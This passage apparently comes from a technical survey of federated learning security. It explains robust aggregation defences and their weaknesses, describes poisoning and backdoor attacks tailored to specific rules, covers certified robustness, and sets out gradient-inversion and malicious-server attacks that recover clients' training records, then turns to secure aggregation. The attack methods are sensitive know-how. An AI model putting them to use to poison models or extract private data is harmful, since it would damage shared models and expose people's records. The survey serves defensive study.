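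Krum requires *n* to be at least 2*f* + 3, so each score covers at least *f* + 1 neighbours. At most *f* − 1 of a malicious update's neighbours can also be malicious, so at least two are honest. Attackers therefore cannot get a low score just by all sending the same update.

Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker. Suppose the model has a single parameter, the four honest clients send updates of +0.1, +0.2, +0.25 and +0.4, and the attacker sends +10. Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbors. The update +0.2 has the lowest score, 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125, so Krum selects it. The attacker's update scores about 187.

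| Rule | Change to the parameter |
|---|---|
| Average of the four honest updates | 0.24 |
| Plain average of all five | 2.19 |
| Median | 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.28 |
| Krum | 0.20 |

All three robust rules stay close to the honest average here, but they can reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) trained a model on CIFAR-10 photographs divided among 1,000 clients with heterogeneous data. Accuracy was 86.6% with both the plain average and the trimmed mean, 86.2% with Multi-Krum and 84.2% with the median. It was 46.9% with Krum, probably because the server sampled 25 clients per round and discarded the updates from 24 of them.

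### Limiting the length of updates

Norm clipping limits the length (norm) of every update to a threshold *M* before the server averages them:

$$\Delta_i \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_i}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert\Delta_i\rVert / M\right)} .$$

With a threshold of 0.5, clipping reduces the attacker's +10 in the example to +0.5, and the average falls from 2.19 to 0.29. Clipping directly counters model replacement, which depends on enlarging an update. It also takes little computation, because the server handles each update once, whereas Krum compares every pair.

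Clipping shortens an update without changing its direction. If *f* of the *n* clients in a round are malicious, they can still move the model by up to *fM*/*n*, where *M* is the clipping threshold, and they can push it in the same direction in every later round. A lower threshold reduces this drift but also slows learning from honest clients.

### Trusted data and combined defences

FLTrust gives the server a small, clean dataset of its own. In each round, the server trains on this data to produce a reference update, Δ<sub>0</sub>, and measures the angle θ<sub>i</sub> between it and each client's update. The cosine of that angle is 1 if both point the same way, 0 at a right angle and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server uses the cosine as a trust score *S<sub>i</sub>*, replacing negative values with zero, and rescales every update to the length of its own:

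$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\sum_j S_j}\sum_i S_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i ,\qquad S_i=\max(0,\cos\theta_i).$$

For example, if the reference has length 1, a client's update of length 10 at an angle of 60° is shrunk to length 1 and gets a trust score of 0.5. An update pointing the opposite way gets a score of zero. This rule does not require most clients to be honest, but it depends on how well the server's data represent the clients' data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *FAROS* that collecting such a dataset conflicts with the purpose of federated learning. The conflict is serious when the data are private messages, but less so when they are images of road signs.

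FLAME targets backdoors and doesn't require the server to have any data of its own. The server first groups the updates by the angles between them and discards those outside the main group. It then clips the rest to the median length, averages them and adds random noise to the new model to try to weaken any remaining backdoor. The amount of noise depends on the median length, so it adapts as training converges. Too much noise would also degrade what the model has legitimately learned.

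### Honest clients with unusual data

Suppose all five clients in the example are honest, and the fifth sends +2.0 because its data is rare. The average of the honest updates is now 0.59, but the median, trimmed mean and Krum still give 0.25, 0.28 and 0.20, as they did when the fifth client was malicious. The server cannot tell from these numbers that it has discarded useful information.

Taking the median of clients' updates can prevent a language model from learning anything about some words. Each client changes the embeddings only of the words it uses, so if fewer than half of the clients in a round use a particular word, the median change to its embedding is zero.

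Loosening the filter to admit unusual clients also makes it easier for attackers to get malicious updates through. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* by running 15 attacks against 17 defences in the same software. Such comparisons are rare, and Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) complain in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that studies use such different datasets, attacks and metrics that readers can hardly compare their results.

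The table gives some of Zhang and colleagues' results for handwritten digits, with several local training steps per round. Accuracy is averaged over eight attacks meant to ruin the model, and attack success over seven attacks, mostly backdoors, meant to cause particular errors.

| Rule | Accuracy, evenly mixed data | Accuracy, heterogeneous data | Attack success, evenly mixed data | Attack success, heterogeneous data |
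|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75.1% | 56.5% | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Median | 85.9% | 59.7% | 59.4% | 49.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.1% | 48.8% | 82.7% | 60.7% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 45.8% | 20.0% | 45.8% |
| FLTrust | 93.3% | 90.8% | 21.0% | 13.8% |
| FLAME | 85.9% | 70.9% | 6.3% | 40.3% |

Heterogeneous data lowered accuracy under every rule. Krum and the trimmed mean preserved accuracy no better than the plain average, although Krum stopped many of the targeted attacks. Norm clipping alone hardly affected those attacks when data were evenly mixed, and they still succeeded 91.0% of the time.

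FLTrust performed best on heterogeneous data, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to a server dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data. An operator might not be able to obtain such a dataset. Another defence, DnC, finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes the updates furthest along it. It did even better on evenly mixed data, with 97.6% accuracy, but fell to 74.5% on heterogeneous data.

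The Min-Max attack, which keeps malicious updates within the range of distances between honest ones, can do much more damage when data is heterogeneous. Average accuracy under this attack, across the defences, was 91.4% with evenly mixed digits and 35.2% with heterogeneous ones. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 73.9% and 71.7%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

### Attacks built for a particular rule

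An attacker who knows the server's rule can test a malicious update before sending it. In the five-client example, suppose the attacker copies the smallest honest update, +0.1, instead of sending +10. The two identical updates now have the lowest Krum score, 0.01, so the server moves the parameter by 0.1 rather than 0.2, which halves the progress of that round.

Fang and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in 2020. In the version for Krum, the attacker first trains the compromised clients honestly and notes whether each parameter goes up or down. The attacker then builds a model in which every parameter moves the opposite way by the same amount, λ. They run Krum on the updates they have, searching for a λ that makes Krum choose the malicious model. If none works, they add more malicious models close to the first, which gives that model near neighbours and lowers its score.

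Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's 2021 method starts from the average *b* of the honest updates available to the attacker and adds a harmful direction *v*:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = b+\gamma v .$$

The attacker then looks for the γ that does the most damage under the server's rule. Against Multi-Krum, this is the largest γ at which the server still selects all the malicious updates. Against the median or trimmed mean, it is the value that moves the server's result furthest from *b*. In later work with colleagues, they obtained the harmful update by training the model to make more errors and adjusted its length to suit the rule.

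Sophisticated attacks do not always do more damage than simple ones. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, Fang and colleagues' attack reduced average accuracy from 71.2% to 50.5%, and random noise reduced it to 50.3%. These averages include defences that noise easily defeats, so they do not mean that noise works equally well against Krum. But a defence tested only against subtle attacks may still be vulnerable to simple ones.

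Most of these attacks also assume that malicious clients share information. *XFED* (2026) proposes an attack in which each compromised device prepares its update alone. This removes the traffic between attackers that a firewall might detect, but it also leaves each attacker with much less information about what honest updates look like.

### How much protection a large system needs

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that earlier research had exaggerated the threat to production systems. Studies of attacks that ruin a model's accuracy had typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. For an app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. The researchers considered at most 0.1% realistic for an attacker who poisons data, and at most 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and alters updates.

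One study tested the plain average and three robust rules (norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean) on three datasets, with 1,000 to 34,000 clients. The attacks included new ones designed for each rule. At the shares of malicious clients it considered realistic, the robust rules lost no more than about one percentage point of accuracy. The study concluded that norm clipping, which needs little computation, was enough, and that limiting how much data each client could contribute would also stop data poisoning.

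Even the plain average usually withstood altered updates, although the paper gives conflicting figures. According to its introduction, altered updates from 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%, but its detailed results show a loss of about 2 percentage points.

The paper compares the model's highest accuracy in any round under attack with its highest accuracy without one, which favours the plain average. In a population of 34,000 clients, 0.01% is three or four attackers, and the server drew 50 clients per round, so an attacker would first appear after about 200 rounds on average. By then the model could have reached a high accuracy, which would still count even if the attacker destroyed the model in the next round. An operator who keeps old copies of the model could go back to one, but could not safely continue training.

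Larger rounds weaken this protection. If 0.01% of phones were malicious, rounds of 6,500 phones, as in the older Gboard system, would include at least one attacker about 48% of the time. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that sampling more clients per round makes altered updates more damaging to a plain average, but not to the robust rules.

They also assumed that operators can keep out fake clients. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) agree that this holds for products such as Gboard and Siri, but not for every app built on third-party software. They propose a mixed attack in which the attacker compromises a few real clients and trains an image generator on their data. The generator gives many fake clients realistic examples to make up for their lack of user data. For routers or security cameras, the attacker might simply buy access to devices already infected.

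For cross-silo systems, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning, which had no effect even when the server used a plain average. They dismissed altered updates as impractical because institutions sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. The flaws in NVIDIA's FLARE weaken the argument about software maintenance.

Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, challenged the reported strength of the defences more directly. They noticed that earlier attacks often pushed a parameter up in one round and down in the next, so the changes cancelled out. Their attack, PoisonedFL, chooses a random direction for each parameter at the start and keeps it throughout training.

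The attacker does not need to know the server's filtering rule or any honest client's data. They compare how the global model moved over the last 50 rounds with the directions they chose. If the server had filtered out every malicious update, about half the directions would match by chance. A clearly higher share means the attack is getting through. Otherwise, the attacker makes the malicious updates 30% smaller and tries again.

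The researchers added 240 false clients to 1,200 genuine ones and tested plain averaging and eight defences on five datasets. The defences included the median, trimmed mean, Multi-Krum, norm clipping, FLTrust and FLAME. The error rate rose by at least 15.84 percentage points in all 45 combinations of method and dataset, and in 29 of them the model did about as badly as random guessing or worse. The researchers also tried to detect clients that always pushed the model in the same directions, but the attacker could avoid detection by reversing a small random selection of directions in each round.

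These results show that the same rules offer little protection to an operator who cannot keep fake clients out. They do not refute Shejwalkar and colleagues' findings for attacks that use 0.01% of clients, because a sixth of all clients in these tests were fake.

### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack below a certain strength can change a prediction, including attacks not yet invented. CRFL, published in 2021, provides one for backdoors. After combining the updates in each round, the server clips the global model's parameter vector to a maximum length and adds random noise. After training, it uses randomised smoothing, which means it makes many noisy copies of the final model, runs each on the input, and takes the most common answer as the prediction.

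Suppose an attack has changed the final parameters slightly. If the change is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the clean and poisoned models are almost the same collection, so their votes cannot differ much. Let *p<sub>A</sub>* be the share of votes for the winning class, *p<sub>B</sub>* the share for the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. A standard result for normally distributed noise says that the winner stays the same if the parameters move by less than

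$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.01, the radius *r* is about 0.013 for a vote of 90% to 10% and about 0.0025 for a vote of 60% to 40%.

This formula covers only the final vote, but the attacker acts during training. CRFL therefore also needs a bound on how far a poisoned training run can depart from a clean one. The clipping and noise in each round limit that difference. Together, the formula and this bound give a limit on the strength of the poisoning for each test input.

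The certificate guarantees that the prediction would have been the same without the attack, but not that it is correct. It does not apply when the vote is too close or the attack exceeds the limit, and it does not cover privacy attacks or inputs altered to fool a model without a backdoor.

CRFL also lowers accuracy substantially. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison without an attack, it reached 64.1% accuracy, while the plain average reached 86.6%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on evenly mixed digits, targeted attacks succeeded 92.0% of the time against CRFL, slightly more often than against the plain average. The proof covers only attacks below the limit, so this result does not contradict it, but it shows that a certificate may offer little protection against a strong attack.

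FLCert instead trains several global models, each on a different group of clients, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Suppose there are 11 separate groups and eight of the models predict the right answer. Two malicious clients can corrupt at most two groups, so the right answer still wins by at least six to five, but a third could change the result. Xie, Fang and Gong point out that the guaranteed accuracy of such methods falls to zero once a moderate number of clients are malicious.

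### Recent defences

FAROS tries to make stealthy backdoors easier to see. The server first puts the updates on a common scale, then raises the size of every entry to a power φ while keeping its sign. With φ = 2, entries of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger is now nine times the smaller instead of three. In Scope, the earlier defence on which FAROS builds, φ is fixed. FAROS adjusts it in each round according to how much the updates' directions vary, which it measures by a quantity *D*:

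$$\varphi = 1+(\varphi_{\max}-1)\,e^{-kD}.$$

The constant *k* sets how quickly φ falls as *D* grows. When the updates are close together, φ is large and magnifies small differences. When they are far apart, φ is close to 1, so the server is less likely to exclude honest clients with unusual data. The server then finds the group of clients with the most similar updates and removes updates that differ too much from the group's centre.

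Hu and colleagues report that their defence resulted in lower attack success and higher accuracy than existing defences across several datasets and models. They assume that most selected clients are honest, and that the attacker knows the averaging rule and can weaken the attack to make it harder to detect.

An attacker who also knew how FAROS works could send a few deliberately scattered updates, which would increase *D* and so reduce the amplification applied to the others. A group of attackers who sent nearly identical updates might also become the trusted core. FoolsGold, an older defence against false clients, instead gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar. That is safer if the operator expects many coordinated false clients, but trusting similar updates is safer if the operator expects a few compromised devices among similar honest ones.

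*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) goes back to using a small dataset on the server, which need not closely resemble the clients' data. The server trains on this dataset, filters the clients' updates and takes the geometric median of the rest, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. The paper calls its algorithm heuristic, so it offers no guarantee like CRFL's.

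The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues still provides the broadest recent figures, but they probably overstate how well the best defences work. Only one of its attacks targets a specific rule, and that rule is Krum, so FLTrust, DnC and FLAME were not tested against attacks designed for them.

### What the platforms provide

Of the platforms in Chen and colleagues' survey, only IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower list robust rules, and all three list Krum. FedScope and Flower also list Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median. Bulyan needs at least 4*f* + 3 clients to withstand *f* attackers, so a round of ten clients could withstand only one attacker.

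Chen and colleagues classify Flower only as a simulator, so by their count two of the three frameworks are for real deployments. They blame the slow adoption of robust rules on complexity, computing demands and the need for extra infrastructure. Lost accuracy may be another reason. Krum, the only rule that all three frameworks offer, cut accuracy from 86.6% to 46.9% in Shejwalkar and colleagues' test without an attack.

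## How updates reveal training data

Most of the filters described above need access to each client's update. The same access can let whoever runs the server work out what data the client trained on, in the simplest case with a single division.

### Recovering a record by division

Take one unit in the first layer of a network. It multiplies each input value *x<sub>j</sub>* by a weight *v<sub>j</sub>*, adds up the results and a bias *b*, and passes on the total:

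$$z=\sum_j v_j x_j + b .$$

To train the unit, the client calculates how the model's error *L* changes with each weight and with the bias. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,x_j ,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}.$$

The factor ∂*L*/∂*z* depends on all the later layers and on the correct answer, but it is the same in both expressions. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient removes it and leaves the input:

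$$x_j=\frac{\partial L/\partial v_j}{\partial L/\partial b}.$$

For example, suppose a client trains on one record with the values 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, and the factor is 0.6. The weight gradients are 0.24, 0.54 and 0.12, and the bias gradient is 0.6. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the original values. The client sends the change in its parameters, but after a single training step this change is the gradient multiplied by a constant, which also cancels in the division.

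The division works only if the record activates the unit. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when *z* is negative, making both gradients zero. Image networks also tend to start with convolutional layers, which scan the picture with small filters. The first fully connected layer comes later, so the division returns that layer's input instead of the picture.

Batches cause a further problem because gradients are averaged across records. Suppose the client's batch also includes a second record with values 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6 and a factor of 0.2. The averaged weight gradients are 0.20, 0.28 and 0.12, and the averaged bias gradient is 0.4. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. This looks like a real record but is a blend of three parts of the first record and one part of the second, and matches neither.

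Some attacks can separate the inputs blended in an update without interfering with training. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, describe two from 2024 and 2025 that recover up to 200 inputs exactly from one batch. Both require fully connected ReLU layers and a batch with fewer examples than each example has values. A batch of 200 small colour photographs with 3,072 values each meets the batch-size condition, but a batch of 200 house sales with 18 values each does not.

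### Reconstruction by search

An attacker can also search for data that would have produced the observed gradient. Zhu and colleagues introduced this method in 2019. The attacker starts with a random image, runs it through the global model and calculates its gradient. They compare this with the client's gradient, adjust the pixels slightly to bring the two closer together, and repeat the process thousands of times. If *g*(*x*) is the gradient for the trial image *x* and *g\** is the client's, the search minimises

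$$D\big(g(x),\,g^{*}\big)+\lambda R(x).$$

Here *D* measures the difference between the gradients, *R* penalises unnatural images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary distance for *D* and no penalty. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues compared the directions of the gradients instead and penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The basic objective has hardly changed since, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025).

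The search is easier if the attacker knows the labels, and the update often reveals them. In a standard classifier, the gradient of each class's bias in the final layer is the probability the model gave that class, minus one if the class is correct. For a single example, only the correct class therefore has a negative gradient. With larger batches, the attacker can still work out the labels fairly easily if no two examples share a label.

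Larger batches make the search harder because the attacker has to find more pixels from the same number of gradient values. Repeated labels make it harder still because images of the same class produce similar gradients, so the attacker can hardly tell their contributions apart. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reconstructed batches of four small photographs and scored the reconstructions for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. The score was 0.74 when all four labels differed and 0.41 when all were the same.

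Guo and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the reconstruction error. This limit grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. Their proof assumes that the search has a single, well-behaved minimum. Neural networks rarely satisfy this assumption, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the formula.

An update reveals less about the training data when the client takes several local training steps, because the client calculates each gradient at different parameter values and sends only the total change. The server then has to simulate the whole local training run for each guess at the data. Guo and colleagues tested this with five passes over the client's data in batches of 16. The similarity score was 0.53 when the server knew the client's training settings, 0.35 when it used the wrong settings, and 0.13 when it treated the update as a single gradient.

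The paper concludes that FedAvg itself resists this attack. But the server normally knows the training settings, because it sends clients the training program. With known settings and the same batch size, the attack scored no lower after five training passes than after one.

Normalisation layers can also make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct training data. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread in the current batch, so the gradient depends on the input in a more complicated way. Valadi and colleagues could not reconstruct images from the standard version of ResNet-18, a common image network, when it trained normally, but they succeeded when the client used fixed statistics instead of those from the current batch. A variant that normalises before each convolution, rather than after it, leaked images even in normal training.

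Normalisation can also give the attacker information, because clients often return running averages of batch statistics. With common settings, the new average is 90% of the old average plus 10% of the current batch's value. If a stored mean rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the batch's mean must have been 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0. Valadi and colleagues used this calculation to strengthen their attack.

### The dispute over practical risk

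Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some of the early attacks that made the danger look general relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. According to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), the first attacks worked poorly on batches of more than eight images, and a later one raised that limit to 48.

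Valadi and colleagues tested newer image networks in conditions that favoured the attacker. The client trained on one picture for one step, and the attacker knew its label. Of five networks trained on full-size photographs, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture. When a second picture was added to the batch, the attacker recovered only noise. The attack also failed on three networks that locate objects in pictures when they trained normally.

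A failed attack might just mean the search got stuck. To check this, the researchers blended the true picture with random noise in gradually changing proportions. At each point, they compared a small step towards the true picture with ten random steps of the same length. For the three object detectors, in 88% to 97% of cases, at least one random step matched the client's gradient better than the step towards the true picture did, so the gradient provided almost no guidance for the search.

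These results come from one target picture per setting, and the attacker had no image generator or other learned knowledge of what pictures look like. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software. The researchers acknowledge that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble those they found vulnerable.

Attackers with more prior knowledge have done better. GradViT, a 2022 attack, used statistics from a pre-trained image network to reconstruct full-size pictures from vision transformers, a family that includes several of the resistant networks. Diana and colleagues also describe a 2025 attack that combines evidence from several rounds. They say its quality still drops sharply when batches exceed 256 full-size pictures, but Valadi and colleagues' attack failed with batches of only two.

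But a convincing picture may contain little information from the client's data. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that uses a pre-trained image generator, replacing the real gradient with random noise. The attack still produced plausible pictures of the right class, because it had the label and the generator could already produce images of such objects. Such an attack might reveal that a client has a photograph of a dog without revealing which dog is in it.

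The risk of accurate reconstruction therefore seems low for a large image network when the server follows the protocol. The evidence is much less reassuring for small networks, text and tabular data.

### Text and lightweight adapters

An attacker trying to recover text has limited choices, because text consists of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed list. If clients change only the embeddings of the words they use, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model, a server that reads an update can list those words without any search, but the list doesn't show their order.

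Attackers can also test every token in the model's vocabulary. Each row of a linear layer's weight gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. If the client's text has fewer tokens than there are numbers in an embedding, these rows cover only a small part of the space of possible embeddings, and the attacker keeps the tokens whose embeddings lie in that part. With embeddings of 768 numbers, the test could work on ten 50-token messages (500 tokens) but not on twenty (1,000 tokens). DAGER, an attack published in 2024, builds on this idea to recover text exactly. Attackers can't do the same with images because there are far too many possible images to test.

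*Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to turn gradients back into data. The attack worked on images and text, and it overcame defences that compress gradients before sending them, but it requires extra data similar to the client's.

Clients that fine-tune a large language model often train only a lightweight adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weight matrix *W* stays fixed, and the client trains two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*:

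$$\text{output}=Wx+BAx .$$

If *A* has eight rows, its gradient also has eight rows, each a weighted sum of the inputs. For a message of 50 tokens, the server therefore gets at most eight weighted sums of 50 embeddings, and testing tokens one by one against *A* will usually fail. This limits exact recovery of longer texts but does not rule out other attacks. For instance, if the client trained on the same message again in later rounds, the server would get more weighted sums.

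In LoRA experiments with image models, Guo and colleagues reconstructed small pictures fairly well but failed on full-size ones, and smaller models leaked less. These results may not carry over to text, where the attacker has a fixed list of candidates. Valadi and colleagues note that a malicious server can also tamper with the adapter's model to make it leak more.

### Servers that alter the model

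A malicious server can send clients a model designed to keep their examples separate in the updates they return. In a 2022 attack by Fowl and colleagues, the server adds an extra layer at the start of the network. Each unit in this layer measures the same property of a picture, such as brightness, against a different threshold.

Suppose a batch contains three pictures with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A unit with a threshold of 0.4 responds to the two brighter ones, and a unit with a threshold of 0.7 responds only to the brightest. The server sets the next layer so that a picture that activates both units contributes equally to their gradients. Subtracting the second unit's gradients from the first's leaves only the middle picture's contribution, and the division described earlier recovers the picture.

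The server chooses the thresholds using similar pictures, so that two pictures in the batch are unlikely to fall between the same two thresholds. With 1,000 thresholds and batches of 64, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 or 61 of the 64 pictures exactly on each of three datasets. The attack did not depend on the pictures' resolution or on how far training had progressed.

Later attacks do not change the network's structure. In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues rescaled the weights so that some units respond to only one example in a batch. The method recovers the original input directly only if the first layer is fully connected. Another attack makes the model less confident about a chosen class, so that examples of that class dominate the gradient. The server still has to search to reconstruct the isolated example.

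LOKI, a 2024 attack, also adds layers but gives each client different filters. Each client's contribution then falls in a different part of the gradient, so the contributions remain separate even when secure aggregation reveals only the sum. Geminio, published in 2025, lets the server's operator describe the pictures they want in ordinary language. The operator then uses a model that relates text to images to help alter the global model so that matching pictures dominate the gradient.

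### Whether clients would notice

A client that knows the agreed structure of the network can easily spot extra layers, but changes to the weights are less obvious. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) presents checks that a client can run before sending an update. One tests for unlikely patterns in the weights. The others compare the new model with the one the client last trained, to find sudden changes in the model's errors or gradients on the client's own data.

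The researchers tested four recent attacks, including Geminio, in 22 combinations of attack, dataset and number of clients. The checks detected every attack. With 100 clients, they raised false alarms in less than 1% of honest rounds on average. With ten clients, the rate reached 34% in one combination and 24% in another, so clients in those two combinations would have refused to take part in many honest rounds.

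Guo and colleagues consider altered-model attacks impractical because clients can easily detect them, but this conclusion depends on clients checking the models they receive. A hospital could run its own checks on every model, but a phone normally runs software from the same company that operates the server, so the checks offer little protection if that company is the attacker. Most phones also take part in a task only once, so they have no earlier model to compare with the new one.

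### An attack that can verify its results

The attack that Diana and colleagues published in April 2026 includes a test that an attacker can use to identify genuine records among those recovered from tabular data. Tabular data has seemed safer than images because a blend of two photographs is usually obvious, whereas an attacker cannot tell by looking that values such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 are a blend of two records.

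The server gives all the units in the first layer the same weights but different biases. Each unit then applies a different threshold to the same weighted total of a record's values, much as Fowl and colleagues' units do with brightness. Comparing neighbouring units isolates the records whose totals fall between two thresholds, a range the researchers call a slice. In each new round, the server ignores the empty slices and divides the others more finely. The server needs to know the range of each value in the records, but it does not need any similar data.

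To check whether a slice contains just one record, the server measures it again in the next round with new random weights in the final layer, which change how much each record contributes. In the earlier example, the first record alone might contribute (0.12, 0.27, 0.06) in one round and (0.04, 0.09, 0.02) in the next. The second result is a third of the first, so both point in the same direction.

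If both records are in the slice, the first measurement might be (0.20, 0.28, 0.12) and the second (0.28, 0.12, 0.20). The proportions differ, so the slice must contain more than one record, and the server divides it further. Once the server has isolated a record, it can also work out the value the model was learning to predict, such as a person's income.

Diana and colleagues prove that this test almost never fails under certain conditions, mainly that no record in a slice is a weighted sum of the others. Rounding errors can still cause mistakes. The test confirms that a record was in the client's data, but not whose record it is.

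In the main experiment, a client trained a fully connected network to predict income from 2,048 California census records. Each round, it sent one gradient calculated over all the records. The attack recovered every record within 11 rounds, with no false ones. An earlier attack by the same researchers needed 20 rounds, even though they gave it the ideal stopping point for that dataset. After four rounds, the earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records but also produced about 430 false ones, and an attacker could not have told them apart.

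The new attack also recovered every record in a dataset of house sales within 11 rounds. Rounding errors prevented it from fully recovering a dataset of smartphone motion data.

FedAvg weakens the attack because the model changes during local training and records can drift across the thresholds. The table shows the average number of correct records, out of 1,024, after 30 rounds of attack on the census data. The number of false records is in brackets.

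| Passes over the data per round | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 (18) | 803 (47) | 804 (182) |
| 2 | 419 (20) | 647 (57) | 863 (116) |
| 3 | 324 (29) | 521 (68) | 761 (136) |
| 5 | 259 (27) | 403 (68) | 547 (138) |

The attack still recovered at least a quarter of the records in every case and more than half in most. But the recovered records were no longer guaranteed to be genuine, and in some settings nearly one in five was false. These tests used a learning rate of only 0.0001, which limits how far the model drifts, and a higher rate would probably hinder the attack more.

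This attack suits a cross-silo project much better than a phone app. The server needs the same client, with the same data, for many rounds. The network's first layer must also be fully connected, which is common for tabular data. Diana and colleagues assume that clients use the model without checking it. A client that checked could easily notice that all 1,000 units in the first layer had identical weights.

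### Membership and group properties

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's, and wants to know whether a hospital trained on it. An attacker who operates the server can calculate the gradient this record would produce and compare it with the hospital's update. A close match suggests the record was in the data. A model also tends to make smaller errors on examples it has trained on, so anyone with access to the finished model can check whether its error on the record is unusually small.

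Membership inference is harder in some ways than reconstruction. In Raj and colleagues' classification, both servers and clients can carry it out, but they need many observations and additional knowledge. Comparing gradients also becomes less reliable as the batch grows, because each record contributes less to the total and similar records produce similar gradients.

Property inference reveals a property of a client's data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain diagnosis. The final layer's bias gradients can show this directly. Suppose that, before training, a model gives each of three classes a probability of one third. If 70%, 20% and 10% of a client's records belong to the three classes, the averaged bias gradients are about −0.37, +0.13 and +0.23. Subtracting each from one third gives the original percentages.

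For other properties, an attacker with similar data can train copies of the model on datasets with and without the property, then train a classifier to tell the resulting updates apart. Large batches protect individual records from reconstruction, but they do not prevent this attack and may even help it, since an average over many records reflects the whole dataset more accurately.

Other clients normally see only the global model. But a client that knows how the server weights the updates can subtract its own contribution from the change in the global model. If there are only two clients, this lets it calculate the other client's update exactly. For example, if two hospitals have equal weight, a parameter has risen by 0.3, and the first hospital's update was +0.2, the second hospital's must have been +0.4. With more clients, the calculation gives an average of the others' updates.

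Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would have to return to hospital. The Swedish data protection authority concluded in 2023 that the local models' weights might contain sensitive information, and that one participant might be able to reconstruct another's data, though not easily. The project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues say that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, as long as projects assess the specific risks.

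The Swedish project used tabular records, whereas Valadi and colleagues tested only images. Diana and colleagues' attack recovers tabular records, but it requires control of the model the victim receives. A hospital that only takes part in training would first have to get the server to distribute such a model, for instance by model replacement. The other hospital's update would then disturb the carefully chosen weights.

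## Hiding individual updates with secure aggregation and differential privacy

Most of the attacks in the previous section start from one client's update, but federated averaging does not require the server to see individual updates. The server needs only the sum of the updates, each weighted by its client's number of examples, and the total number of examples. Secure aggregation gives the server these totals while hiding each client's contribution. Differential privacy limits what the totals and the finished model can reveal.

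### Masks that cancel

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues presented a protocol designed for phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), and much later work builds on it. In the protocol's basic form, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts.

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 2 and 9. They calculate modulo 100, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 99, like hours on a clock. A and B agree on the mask 37, A and C on 81, and B and C on 24. In each pair, the client whose letter comes first adds the mask.

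| Client | Value | Masks | Result | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +37, +81 | 123 | 23 |
| B | 2 | −37, +24 | −11 | 89 |
| C | 9 | −81, −24 | −96 | 4 |

The server adds 23, 89 and 4 to get 116, which wraps around to 16. This is the correct sum because each mask is added once and subtracted once. The server cannot learn anything about A's value from 23 alone, since any value could have produced it with suitable masks.

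A real update contains many numbers, including fractions and negative ones. Clients limit the range of these numbers, convert them to whole numbers and mask each one separately. The modulus has to be larger than the largest possible sum, or the true total would wrap around as well.

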